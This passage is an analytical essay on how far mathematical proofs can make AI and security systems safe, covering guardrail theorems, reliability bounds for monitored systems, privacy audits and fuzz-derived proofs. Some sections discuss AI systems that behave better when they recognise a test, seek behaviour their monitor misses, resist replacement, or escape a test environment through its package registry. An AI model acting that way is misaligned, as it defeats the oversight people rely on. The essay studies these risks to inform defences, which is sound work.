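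The same paper also argues that no algorithm can keep a general AI verified through every change it might make to itself, though it accepts that a verifier can check the AI as it is at one moment. Asking a second AI to supervise the first doesn't help, because the supervisor would have to be equally general and would need checking too. A developer could instead reject any change that doesn't come with a proof, which is close to Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that rewrites its own code. The paper counts this among the strategies that choose a place within the trade-off without removing it. The system would have to forgo improvements it couldn't prove safe, while competitors might not.

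### Vassilev's theorem about guardrails

A theorem by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, attracted more attention. Guardrails are the filters and rules that companies put around a language model to block harmful requests. Most readers understood the theorem the way a Help Net Security headline put it, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) does draw that conclusion, but its proof establishes something else.

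He starts with a policy and the set of prompts it blocks. The set is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding a harmless opening. He then considers a checker, which confirms a statement only when given a valid proof. His theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement about the blocked prompts that the checker can never confirm.

The argument uses the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is one of the blocked prompts. For any n there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose the checker could confirm it for some x when n is a million. Someone could then write a program that searches all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some prompt, and prints that prompt.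 The search instructions have a fixed length, say 10,000 bits, and writing down the number one million takes another 20. This program of 10,020 bits would print a prompt that, according to the confirmed statement, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement for any x when n is a million.

The argument is a version of a theorem Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, and it works as long as the checker never confirms anything false. But the statement nobody can confirm is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or whether the policy blocks it, since every x in the proof is a prompt the policy already blocks. The search program also has to go through the blocked prompts one by one, so the proof assumes that a short program can recognise them.

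Vassilev nevertheless continues, "Thus, there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". This doesn't follow. A policy that blocks every prompt meets the conditions of the theorem, so there are true statements about its blocked prompts that no checker can confirm, yet no prompt evades it. Such a policy would be useless. The theorem doesn't address the important question of how many harmless requests a filter must refuse to stop all the harmful ones.

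Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This version has an additional problem, because in one of its two cases the statement about program length is false. He counts the checker's failure to confirm that statement as an example of the theorem, even though a properly working checker wouldn't confirm a false statement.

The practical claim may still be right. Vassilev points out that language is ambiguous, so a request such as "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief. He also cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. The theorem by Ball and colleagues about time-lock puzzles comes closer to the headline claim because it concerns harmful prompts that a filter lets through, although it needs cryptographic assumptions and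 a specially designed model. Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover quickly would be sensible without any theorem.

His paper is itself an example of a correct proof about the wrong definition. The formal statement differs from what people wanted to know, which is hard to notice from only the theorem and the sentence after it.

### Whether the system is an opponent

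Cryptographers assume that someone is trying to break every system they design. An AI system might not be trying to break anything, so a flawed proof about it could be much less dangerous than a flawed proof about a cipher.

Suppose a proof overlooks a kind of harmful input that makes up one in a billion of all possible inputs. A system that receives 10,000 random inputs a day would meet one about every 270 years. A program that tried a thousand random inputs a second would find one in about twelve days, and someone who understood the system could find one faster. The same gap is therefore almost harmless or very serious depending on whether anyone is looking for it.

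Omohundro wants proofs because testing is not enough against attackers. If the inputs in use resemble the inputs in the tests, the test results bound the failure rate, and a proof adds little. But an attacker looks for the rare cases that the tests missed, and Omohundro expects AI systems that know every published vulnerability to make such attackers common.

If training has given an AI system the goals its developers wanted, the system has no reason to search for gaps in the proof. But developers want a proof mainly because they can't be sure that training worked, so it would be circular to assume this when judging how much the proof protects them. Training can also lead a model to search for gaps without any hostile intent, as it would if developers rewarded the model for every proof that a kernel accepts. Outsiders will attack a useful system in any case. Paul Christiano has argued that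 an adversary will probably deliberately cause any serious failure before it arises by itself.

Proofs have an advantage over other safeguards because a correct proof about a system covers strong attackers as well as weak ones, whereas a system that withstands a weak attacker in testing may fail against a strong one. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no amount of intelligence lets a system prove something false or do what a proof has shown to be impossible. That is true within the proof's model, but the 2026 faults in Lean let people get proofs of False accepted, and the attack on WPA2 did nothing that the 2005 proof had ruled out. A more capable system would be better at finding such weaknesses.

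The openings may also be outside everything that people have verified. Omohundro wants to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, for example with software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak keys. One commenter replied that a hostile AI could build its own facilities somewhere hidden, where none of these proofs would apply. Omohundro called this issue potentially huge. The end state he hopes for requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before that would be the most dangerous.

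### Time to correct mistakes

Wei Dai doubted that AI researchers would have decades to improve their definitions, as cryptographers had. *Security Mindset* describes how software engineers learned to prevent a common attack in which someone types a malicious script into a form on a website. Its author tested the same organisation every year and reported the same vulnerability, because the programmers kept adding filters for the latest version of the attack. The industry understood only after many failed fixes that the correct remedy is to encode anything a user types before displaying it, so that the browser never runs it. The author expects alignment researchers to have far fewer failures to learn from, because the first serious one has a high chance of being fatal.

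This premise separates alignment from cryptography more than any other. When cryptographers broke SIKE, NIST removed it from consideration and the other schemes were unaffected, but an AI system that had taken control of its own servers might not allow anyone to replace it. However, the premise doesn't apply to every alignment failure. When agents left OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, people could study what had happened and change their models of the system. Proofs about narrow systems will also fail in ways that people can correct, and designers could learn from these failures before they rely on proofs about more powerful systems. How much they would learn is uncertain, since a weaker system may not reveal the mistakes that a stronger one could exploit.

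AI may also speed up finding and correcting mistakes. In 2024 Omohundro reported predictions that AI systems would prove theorems at the level of a human with a PhD by 2026, and the Lean proofs that companies released that year suggest this was roughly right. If a designer changes a definition, someone has to redo the proof, as happened with the drafts of TLS 1.3. An AI system that could redo it overnight would remove much of the delay.

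Dickson conceded that AI would help with proving, but argued that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in describing the world and deciding what counts as safe. He thought substantial help with these would come only from superintelligent AI, which would be too late. The evidence since then supports his distinction between proving and these earlier steps. Translation programs often turn an ordinary statement into a formal one that means something else, and the faults in libcrux's specifications show that people make similar mistakes. The evidence doesn't support his view that AI would be little help before superintelligence, at least for verifying software. The 2026 bug hunts found faults in checkers and in unverified code that people had missed for years. These discoveries also improve the models that later proofs use.

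### ARIA's programme

The largest public experiment with these ideas is at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Its plan began with *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), which proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs to ensure that powerful AI systems interact as intended with real systems and populations. In August 2026 ARIA moved this work into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. It says the remit continues in full and no active funding changed.

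The research programme under this plan, Safeguarded AI, now has two parts. One makes long-term bets on the theory and tools for formal methods that use AI. The other pays teams to apply what already works to important practical problems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still describes ambitious goals, including physical control systems with quantitative guarantees and AI that can work without a person overseeing every step.

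A 2026 call for projects was much closer to ordinary software verification. Teams were to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs of their main properties, using AI for the laborious searching. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports the reasoning behind the call, which is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" because a checker examines whatever the AI produces. Omohundro had recommended the same arrangement, in which an untrusted system supplies a design and a proof, and a small trusted program checks the proof.

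*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It predicts that AI coding tools will make verification practical for infrastructure that was previously too expensive to verify, but acknowledges that proofs can't eliminate every risk.

In Keystone, one of the projects funded by ARIA's call, researchers from Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL are building software that runs language models for many customers at once, with machine-checked guarantees that it behaves correctly. Requests from different customers often share a graphics chip, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another or shut down a service that many people depend on. The designers can state precisely what the software must do to prevent such faults, and they are verifying code that people or AI systems wrote for this purpose.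 Such a proof would resemble the ones about CompCert and HACL*, and it could fail for the same reasons, such as a mistake in the description of the chip. It would not cover what the language model tells customers.

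## How much confidence a proof should add

Customers of a system like Keystone have to decide how much safer its proofs make them. That depends on how likely the safety argument is to be flawed and how large the risk is if it is. People who assess rare disasters have ways to include both in their calculations.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined reports that put the chance of a catastrophe very low, such as risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might threaten humanity. Such a report gives the probability of catastrophe on the condition that its own argument is sound, but readers want the probability without that condition. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

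P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, in which case the risk is really one in a hundred. The possible flaw adds 0.001 × 0.01 to the risk, which brings the total to about one in a hundred thousand. That is ten thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would roughly halve it.

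For a proof that a disaster is impossible, P(X | A) is zero, so all the remaining risk comes from the second term. If a flawed proof leaves the risk at its original level, a proof with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed cuts the risk by a factor of a thousand, however strong its theorem is.

An undiscovered flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues accept this for estimates in general, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room below it. They also argue that, even though any argument might be flawed, a second one still helps if it is independent of the first. But two proofs about the same AI system would probably share a specification, and a mistake in it would undermine both.

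Ord and colleagues estimate P(A) by splitting it into the chance that the background theory is adequate, the chance that the model built from it is adequate, and the chance that the calculations are correct. Suppose these are 99, 90 and 99.9 percent for some alignment proof. Their product is 89.0 percent. A flawless proof checker would raise the last figure to 100 percent but the product only to 89.1 percent, because most of the doubt is about the model.

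### How often published proofs are wrong

The one-in-a-thousand figure in these examples is a guess. Ord and colleagues compared it with retractions of biomedical papers. By one statistical estimate, journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

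The best-known figures on errors in mathematics papers come from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. His *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022) examines 84 of the algebraist George Bergman's reviews of published papers, which Bergman read more carefully than most reviewers do. Bergman had found what Lamport judged to be serious errors in 28 of the papers, and 11 of those stated a false result. In the first 51 reviews, two of the false results came from relying on other papers that Bergman had found to be wrong. All the papers were in Bergman's specialty, and Lamport had to judge which mistakes were more than misprints. He knew of no other data. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), Lamport admitted that for years he had told audiences that about a third of papers contain false theorems, when he should have said false theorems or faulty proofs.

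A faulty proof does less harm when its theorem is true. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay, gives many anecdotal examples of faulty proofs whose theorems turned out to be true. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and she could repair all but one, a late attempt at a famous open problem. Mathematicians seem to be good at guessing which statements are true, but this is only partly reassuring about security proofs, because the faulty proofs for OCB2 and the identity-based signature scheme covered systems that attackers could break.

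*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports on 50 theorems from a leading journal that were translated into Lean, reviewed by hand and then audited by AI models. Seven of the theorems were false as printed, mostly because the paper had left out a trivial assumption. Eleven others had been translated incorrectly, even after the hand review. In the work on *PaperFormalizer* (2026), a system that helps authors check and formalise their papers, 5 of the 7 results in one paper and 15 of the 29 in another needed some revision, though the repairs mostly preserved the main results.

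Error counts can be wrong. For *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), reviewers produced 18 documents on proofs that OpenAI's models had written, and they confirmed no substantive mistake in a main result. They withdrew one objection because the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure in a formula into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula. One reviewer also did not consider some of the analytic work fully checked.

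Larger surveys use AI models as readers. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues, which publish many theorems about AI. It found at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24 to 36 percent of the papers, depending on the venue. Human reviewers confirmed 83 percent of the flagged mistakes they checked, and the checker caught 60 percent of the mistakes planted to test it. The survey counts wrong tables and misdescribed data as well as faulty proofs, so it can't give a rate for proofs alone. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, flagged 3.6 to 13.6 percent of mathematics papers, depending on the field. His figures deserve little weight, because he doesn't report how many flags people confirmed, and he gives the rate for one field as 6.1 percent in some places and 0 in others.

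Cryptography has no measured rate of flawed proofs. Koblitz and Menezes tabulate major security claims whose proofs contained fallacies, and Bernstein keeps a running list of faulty proofs, but neither counts the proofs that people examined closely and found correct.

These figures suggest that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic for a new proof that only a few people have read, though none of them gives the probability that a particular alignment proof is flawed. If the chance of a flaw is one in ten, the total in the first example rises from one in a hundred thousand to one in a thousand. Machine checking would make reasoning errors much rarer, but it would not catch mistakes like the eleven wrong translations.

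### Backing a tested part with a proved one

Engineers seldom rely on a proof alone. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, which was assessed in the early 1990s, has two shutdown systems, either of which can shut down the reactor by itself. The primary one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults at all.

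Multiplying the failure rates of two such systems would underestimate how often both fail. Suppose one demand in a hundred is difficult, and each system fails on a tenth of the difficult demands and none of the easy ones. Each then fails on one demand in a thousand, and multiplying gives one in a million. But each system fails only on difficult demands, so when one fails, the other has a one in ten chance of failing too. Both therefore fail on one demand in ten thousand, a hundred times more often than multiplying suggests.

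Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found that multiplication does work if the second number is the chance that the simple, proved part is imperfect, rather than its failure rate. Imperfect means that it would fail on at least one demand. The chance that both parts fail on a random demand is at most the failure rate of the complex, tested part times the chance that the proved part is imperfect. With a failure rate of 0.001 and a 0.01 chance of imperfection, the bound is 0.00001, or one in a hundred thousand.

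The whole system fails only if the tested part fails and the proved part is imperfect. In their proof, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect proved part fails whenever the tested part does. The system's chance of failure is then the chance that the tested part fails and the proved part is imperfect. Whether the proved part is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so learning that it is imperfect doesn't change the probability that the tested part will fail on this demand. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities multiply.

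Suppose a hundred teams each build a proved part as carefully as this one, and one of the parts is imperfect. In ninety-nine plants the combined system never fails. In the plant with the imperfect part, it fails at most once in a thousand demands. The average failure rate is then at most one in a hundred thousand demands, although no single plant fails at the average rate.

The 0.01 has to allow for mistakes in the specification, the model and the reasoning. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 0.01 and 0.0001 are credible for simple, carefully verified software, but admit that people have no experience assessing such probabilities.

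The independence also holds only if the two numbers are known. In practice assessors have only beliefs about them, and a belief about one can affect a belief about the other. For example, if the tested part fails in a trial, an assessor may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would make the proved part doubtful too. To account for this, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability, C, that some common fault defeats both parts. They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value, which raises the bound in the example to about 0.00002. Even if both other numbers fell to 0.0001, C would keep the total above 0.00001.

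An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 had a common fault of this kind. Two of its engines stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one in charge, which the system had rated healthier, could not send commands. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both control computers had failed. The pumps and the alarm both failed because the system counted a computer that could not send commands as working.

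Littlewood and Povyakalo take another approach to linked beliefs in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby describe this approach as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 percent sure that the tested part's failure rate is below 0.0001, and 90 percent sure that the other part's chance of imperfection is below 0.0001, can be at least 85 percent sure that the product of the two is below one in a hundred million, which leaves up to 15 percent doubt about that bound.

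### When an attacker chooses the demand

All of this assumes random demands, but an attacker chooses the demand. If he can find one input on which the tested part fails, he can use it every time, however rarely that part fails in ordinary use. The tested part's failure probability then rises from 0.001 to 1, and the bound rises from one in a hundred thousand to one in a hundred. The 0.01 probability that the proved part is imperfect doesn't change, because an attacker can't affect whether that part is perfect, and a perfect part has no failing input to find.

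The same change affects the formula of Ord and colleagues. In the first example, the chance of disaster was one in a hundred if the argument was flawed. If an attacker can find and exploit any weakness that the flaw left open, that chance approaches 1, and the total risk approaches one in a thousand, which is the chance of a flaw.

Even an unskilled attacker can make a part with a failure rate of 0.001 fail by trying often enough. The probability of at least one failure is 63 percent after 1,000 random demands and over 99 percent after 5,000. Without the proved part, the system will almost certainly fail eventually. With it, the chance that the system ever fails rises towards 1 percent but no higher, because there is a 99 percent chance that the proved part is perfect. The proof reduces the risk by a factor of a hundred both in ordinary use and under attack, but under attack it provides nearly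 all of the protection.

Testing still contributes something. The bound assumes that if the proved part has a hole, some input that exploits it will also defeat the tested part. A real attacker has to find such an input, and the attack fails if the tested part catches every input that exploits the hole. But a low average failure rate is poor evidence that the tested part would catch them all.

An attacker also makes the 0.01 harder to justify, because the software must be perfect on every input the attacker can produce, including ones the designers never thought of, such as SSH packets arriving one block at a time. A value that seems cautious for a reactor's shutdown system may be too low for software exposed to the internet.

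### An AI system as the tested part

One way to apply this to AI is to let a capable system do the work while a small verified program monitors it and raises an alarm if it breaks a safety rule. Littlewood and Rushby analyse this arrangement for aircraft. The rate of undetected failures is at most the main system's failure rate times the chance that the monitor is imperfect, plus an allowance for anything the two share, such as sensors. If the main system breaks a safety rule once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is one undetected failure per million hours, plus that allowance.

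The failure rate of once in 1,000 hours must come from tests that match real use. Littlewood and Rushby require test cases to occur with the same probabilities as in operation, and the check on each result to be sound. An AI system that behaves better when it recognises a test would make the measured failure rate too low. If it also looks for behaviour that the monitor misses, its failures will tend to happen where the monitor is weakest. The one in a million figure then no longer applies, leaving the one in a thousand chance that the monitor is imperfect, plus the allowance for shared parts. That allowance may be large, since the AI may be able to influence the information the monitor receives.

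A monitor can also work as designed and still do harm. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903 went into a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as bad data from a faulty electronic connection and triggered a reset. The plane really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between a monitored property and the real danger can't be called perfect or imperfect, because it is better in some situations than others. It behaves like the tested part's failure rate, which an attacker can push to 1. This is a problem for a proof that an AI system satisfies a general test of harmlessness, because such a test is at best a good approximation, and the AI or its users can look for cases it gets wrong. A narrow property, such as never sending data to an address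 outside a fixed list, can be exactly what the designers want, so it is reasonable to claim that its chance of imperfection is small.

British assessors usually refuse to accept a failure probability below about one in ten thousand or one in a hundred thousand for any system, whatever the calculations show. The limit allows for doubts that nobody can remove. For a capable AI system that might act as an adversary, the defensible limit would be much higher. Anyone who accepted even one in a hundred would be assuming that the system's proof is as trustworthy as the simple, carefully verified software in Littlewood and Rushby's example.

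## Combining proofs with adversarial testing

Littlewood and Rushby's bound uses testing for one part of a system and proof for another. Engineers can also use both on the same part, by attacking a system already proved safe. This is worth doing because testing and proof can each settle some questions that the other can't.

### What tests and proofs can settle

A claim that a system is safe covers every input, so a single input that breaks the system disproves it, and anyone can confirm the failure by running that input again. If a million inputs pass, the claim is established only for those million. As Kang and Kim explain in terms from logic, one example is enough to show that an exploit exists, but only a proof can show that none does, because that claim is about all possible inputs.

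A cleverer search doesn't change this. Kang and Kim prove, under mild conditions, that any computer program that generates attacks and uses a computable rule to decide when to stop will stop on infinitely many unsafe systems without finding the flaw. A model trained on every known exploit would find more flaws within a given budget, but its failure to find one still wouldn't prove a system safe. The theorem doesn't rule out a safety proof for a particular system, just as the undecidability of the halting problem doesn't rule out a proof that a particular program halts.

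A real computer has limited memory, so in principle someone could check every state it can reach. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Kang and Kim say that a statement is "assured" only if a proof of it is available, and they allow no degrees of assurance. This is too strict for a system that receives random inputs. If such a system fails on one input in a thousand, it has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 random tests in a row, so passing them all is good evidence that it fails less often than that. The strict view is about right for a system with determined attackers.

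### Where the risk remains after a proof

According to Kang and Kim, an accepted proof makes a deployed system safe only if the checker is sound, the logical theory is consistent, the formal definition of a violation matches what people mean by one, and the deployed system can't do anything that the model can't.

They illustrate the last condition with the July escape from OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI had tested the environment on the understanding that its package registry was for fetching software, but agents found they could also make it send requests to other servers. If someone had proved the environment safe using OpenAI's description of the registry, the proof would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

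Mathematicians usually reuse their theory and basic definitions without re-examining them for each new theorem, and the more people use them, the more likely someone is to notice a fault. But each deployed system has to be checked against its model separately, and attackers look for mismatches. So when a program has a correctness proof, testers should spend little time running it on ordinary inputs and more time looking for things the real system does that the model doesn't include.

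### Differential privacy

In research on machine learning privacy, proofs and attacks measure the same quantity. A model trained on medical records may reveal something about the patients. Differential privacy, which cryptographers helped to define in 2006, limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record.

Consider two datasets that are the same except that one contains an extra record. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models. The training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

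P(model in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the record) + δ

and the same is true with the two datasets swapped. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.1, so adding a record can make any outcome at most about 10 percent more likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Developers usually choose a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

Differentially private training algorithms limit each record's influence and add random noise. At each step, the program computes how each record would change the model, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit, adds up the changes, and adds noise in proportion to that limit. A proof then gives a value of ε for the whole procedure.

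The definition resembles Goldwasser and Micali's game for encryption. An attacker receives the model and guesses whether a certain record was in the training data, which is called a membership inference attack. An attacker who can't tell whether the record was there can't reconstruct it either, so preventing this attack also prevents worse ones.

Let S be the set of models for which the attacker answers "yes". The probability that he says "yes" when the record was in the data is his true positive rate, TPR. The probability that he says "yes" when it wasn't is his false positive rate, FPR. Putting these into the definition gives

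TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Subtracting δ, dividing by FPR and taking the natural logarithm gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Every attack therefore sets a minimum for ε. Suppose the attacker says "yes" for 5 percent of models trained with the record and 0.1 percent of models trained without it, and δ is 0.00001. Then ε must be at least ln((0.05 − 0.00001) / 0.001), or about 3.9. A claim that ε is 1 would be false, because with that ε and the same false positive rate, no attack could have a true positive rate above 0.27 percent.

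The proof gives an upper bound on ε, and the attack gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, something is wrong. If the two are close, the attack is nearly as strong as the proof allows.

### An audit that found a bug

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Debugging Differential Privacy* to check backpropagation clipping, a new training method whose developers had published their code. The developers reported a model that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9 percent accuracy, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001, about 30 times better than the previous state of the art. Ignoring δ, this ε means that an attacker who starts out thinking a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data can never become more than about 55 percent sure either way.

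The auditors took a picture of a digit, gave it the wrong label, and put a checkerboard pattern in one corner to give it a distinctive effect on the model. They trained 100,000 models on the standard 60,000 digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus this picture. They then measured each model's loss on the picture, which is high when the model's answer is far from the label. If the loss was below 2.64, they guessed that the picture had been in the training data.

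They guessed "yes" for 4,922 of the models trained with the picture and for 174 of those trained without it. If ε had really been 0.21, an attack with 174 false positives would have produced at most about 216 true positives on average.

Those raw counts give a minimum ε of 3.3, but luck may have affected them. Allowing for luck, the true positive rate was almost certainly above 4,491 in 100,000 and the false positive rate below 274 in 100,000. Those bounds put ε above 2.79, 13 times the claimed value, with less than a one in ten billion chance of being wrong. At an ε of 2.79, an attacker could go from 50 percent to 94 percent sure. The auditors had also chosen the picture and the threshold using separate models, which they then discarded. If they had chosen the most successful attack and measured it on the same models, they might have mistaken luck for a leak.

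The error was in the code. The program trained on batches of 4,096 records and averaged their losses, which divided each record's contribution by 4,096. It then limited each divided contribution to 0.01. However, it calculated the noise as if the division came after the limit, and so divided by 4,096 again. The noise was therefore 4,096 times too small. Correcting the error made the model much less accurate, so much of the method's apparent advantage had probably come from the missing noise.

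A simple check would have caught this. If each of 4,096 records can add at most s to the total, the total can't exceed 4,096 × s. The program set s to 0.01 / 4,096, so the total should never have exceeded 0.01, but it did. The proof depends on this limit on each record, which shows how a proof can suggest what to test. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

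Passing the audit would have been much weaker evidence than failing it, because differential privacy is a guarantee about every possible record. If the picture the auditors chose had revealed nothing, another might still have done so. An auditor who looks only at the model's loss would also miss some leaks. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that noise generated in floating-point arithmetic can leave traces in the last digits of a published number, so that some results are possible with one of two datasets and impossible with the other.

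### Privacy audits in 2025 and 2026

The audit could have rejected the claimed value with 99 percent confidence using a thousand models instead of 200,000, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. But developers of large models can't afford to train them even a few dozen times for an audit.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) introduced a way to test a privacy claim with a single training run. The auditor prepares, say, 1,000 unusual records and flips a coin to decide whether to include each one. After training, he guesses which records were included. If ε is 0.21 and δ is zero, he can expect to get at most about 552 right, however good his attack is. If he gets 700 right, the privacy claim is almost certainly false.

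*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) brought the attack's figure close to the true value on standard datasets while only doubling the computation, with a technique that developers can add to the most widely used privacy software. One bug it cites is that an example program for Google's JAX library reused a random-number key. Reusing the key produces the same noise twice, so subtracting one result from another removes the noise, much as a repeated keystream did in Wi-Fi. If the true totals are 5 and 3 and the noise is 4 both times, the published numbers are 9 and 7, and subtracting them gives the true difference, 2.

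*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) aims to produce a tight lower bound on ε, meaning one close to the true value, from a single training run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) reviews the field against three goals: an audit should take little compute, cover the whole training process, and give a tight lower bound.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) reduces the computation needed by testing the parts of a program separately. The auditor runs the program once and records the data that reach each component that adds noise. He then runs each component many times on those data to estimate how much it reveals, and combines the estimates into one ε and δ for the whole program. He doesn't have to repeat slow preparatory steps or trust the program's own calculation of its privacy loss. The estimate applies only to the path through the program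 that he recorded and the pair of datasets he chose, and the program might reveal more on other paths.

### Letting rivals attack first

Cryptographers combined proofs with attacks long before anyone audited a machine-learning model. When the US government needed a new standard cipher in the 1990s, NIST invited public proposals and published them so that anyone, including the competing teams, could try to break them. The winner became AES, the cipher that Wi-Fi and most web connections use.

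NIST did the same when it asked for systems that would resist quantum computers. In December 2017 it published 69 complete proposals, and within weeks people had broken several of them. By Daniel Bernstein's count, attackers had broken about half of the 69 by 2023. He counts a scheme as broken if an attack leaves it weaker than NIST's minimum, even if nobody can yet carry out the attack. The broken schemes include about a third of those NIST chose for its second round, so a year of public attacks and expert judgement did not remove all the weak ones. Rainbow, one of three finalists for digital signatures, lasted until 2022, when Ward Beullens recovered a secret key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop, and researchers broke SIKE later that year.

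The incentives help explain why competitions find so many faults. Competing teams gain when a rival proposal fails, and researchers without a proposal can still publish a successful attack. This avoids the problem Koblitz and Menezes worried about, that a proof discourages people from studying a protocol. Each proposal also states how much work a break should take, so attackers can refute that claim with an attack that takes less.

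Public contests in which people attack AI agents create the same incentives, but there is usually no comparable claim to refute. If someone gets an agent to leak a password, this shows that the agent can leak passwords, but its developer may never have claimed otherwise. For a contest to test an agent the way NIST's competitions tested ciphers, the developer would have to state in advance what the agent won't do, and under what attacks.

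### Hybrid key exchange

A competition can't show that the survivors are secure, so cryptographers also try to limit the damage if one of them isn't. Major browsers now agree on keys by running two methods at once, an elliptic-curve method called X25519 and the newer ML-KEM. Each method gives the browser and the server a shared secret. They feed both secrets into a hash function, which scrambles its input into a fixed-length number, and use the output as the key.

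The simplest version would XOR the two secrets. If they are 0110 and 1010, the key is 1100. An attacker who breaks only the second method learns 1010, but all sixteen possible keys remain equally likely.

The combined key is therefore safe if either method is safe. X25519 has withstood attack for much longer than ML-KEM, but a large quantum computer would break it. ML-KEM should withstand quantum computers, but its security depends on a newer assumption. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a combination of X25519 and SIKE on real web connections. Anyone who recorded those connections can now recover the SIKE secrets, but still can't read the traffic without also breaking X25519.

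The design must resist attackers who can alter messages. Suppose the key depends only on the two secrets, and the second method is so badly broken that an attacker can find a different ciphertext containing the same second secret. He can then substitute that ciphertext for the second one and request decryption of the altered pair. A chosen-ciphertext attacker is allowed to do this because the altered pair isn't the one under attack, and the answer is the key he wants. Hashing the ciphertexts along with the secrets prevents this, because changing either ciphertext then changes the key.

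The two methods must also fail for different reasons. If a device's random numbers are predictable, an attacker can compute both secrets, and the combination gives no protection. Littlewood and Rushby allowed for this kind of common fault with their probability C.

A developer could build a similar combination for an AI agent by allowing an action only if two separate monitors approve it. A harmful action is blocked if either monitor detects it. However, this also blocks every harmless action that either monitor rejects, whereas hybrid key exchange adds only a little data to each connection. Both monitors may miss the same harmful actions, especially if they are language models trained on similar text.

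### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Software developers already have many adversarial tests that they can turn into specifications. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company.

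The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually runs fuzzers on open-source software. For each library, the maintainers had written short programs, called entry points, that pass arbitrary data to the library so that a fuzzer can look for crashes. Claude turned these into formal statements that the programs don't crash on any input, whereas a fuzzer checks only the inputs it tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. "No crash" means that the program exits normally, without a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).

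The sixteen fuzzers that attacked lean-zip made about 1,500 runs a second. At that rate, trying every possible eight-byte file would take nearly 400 million years. Fuzzers choose their inputs much more cleverly than by trying every file, but even for files this small they test only a small fraction of the possibilities.

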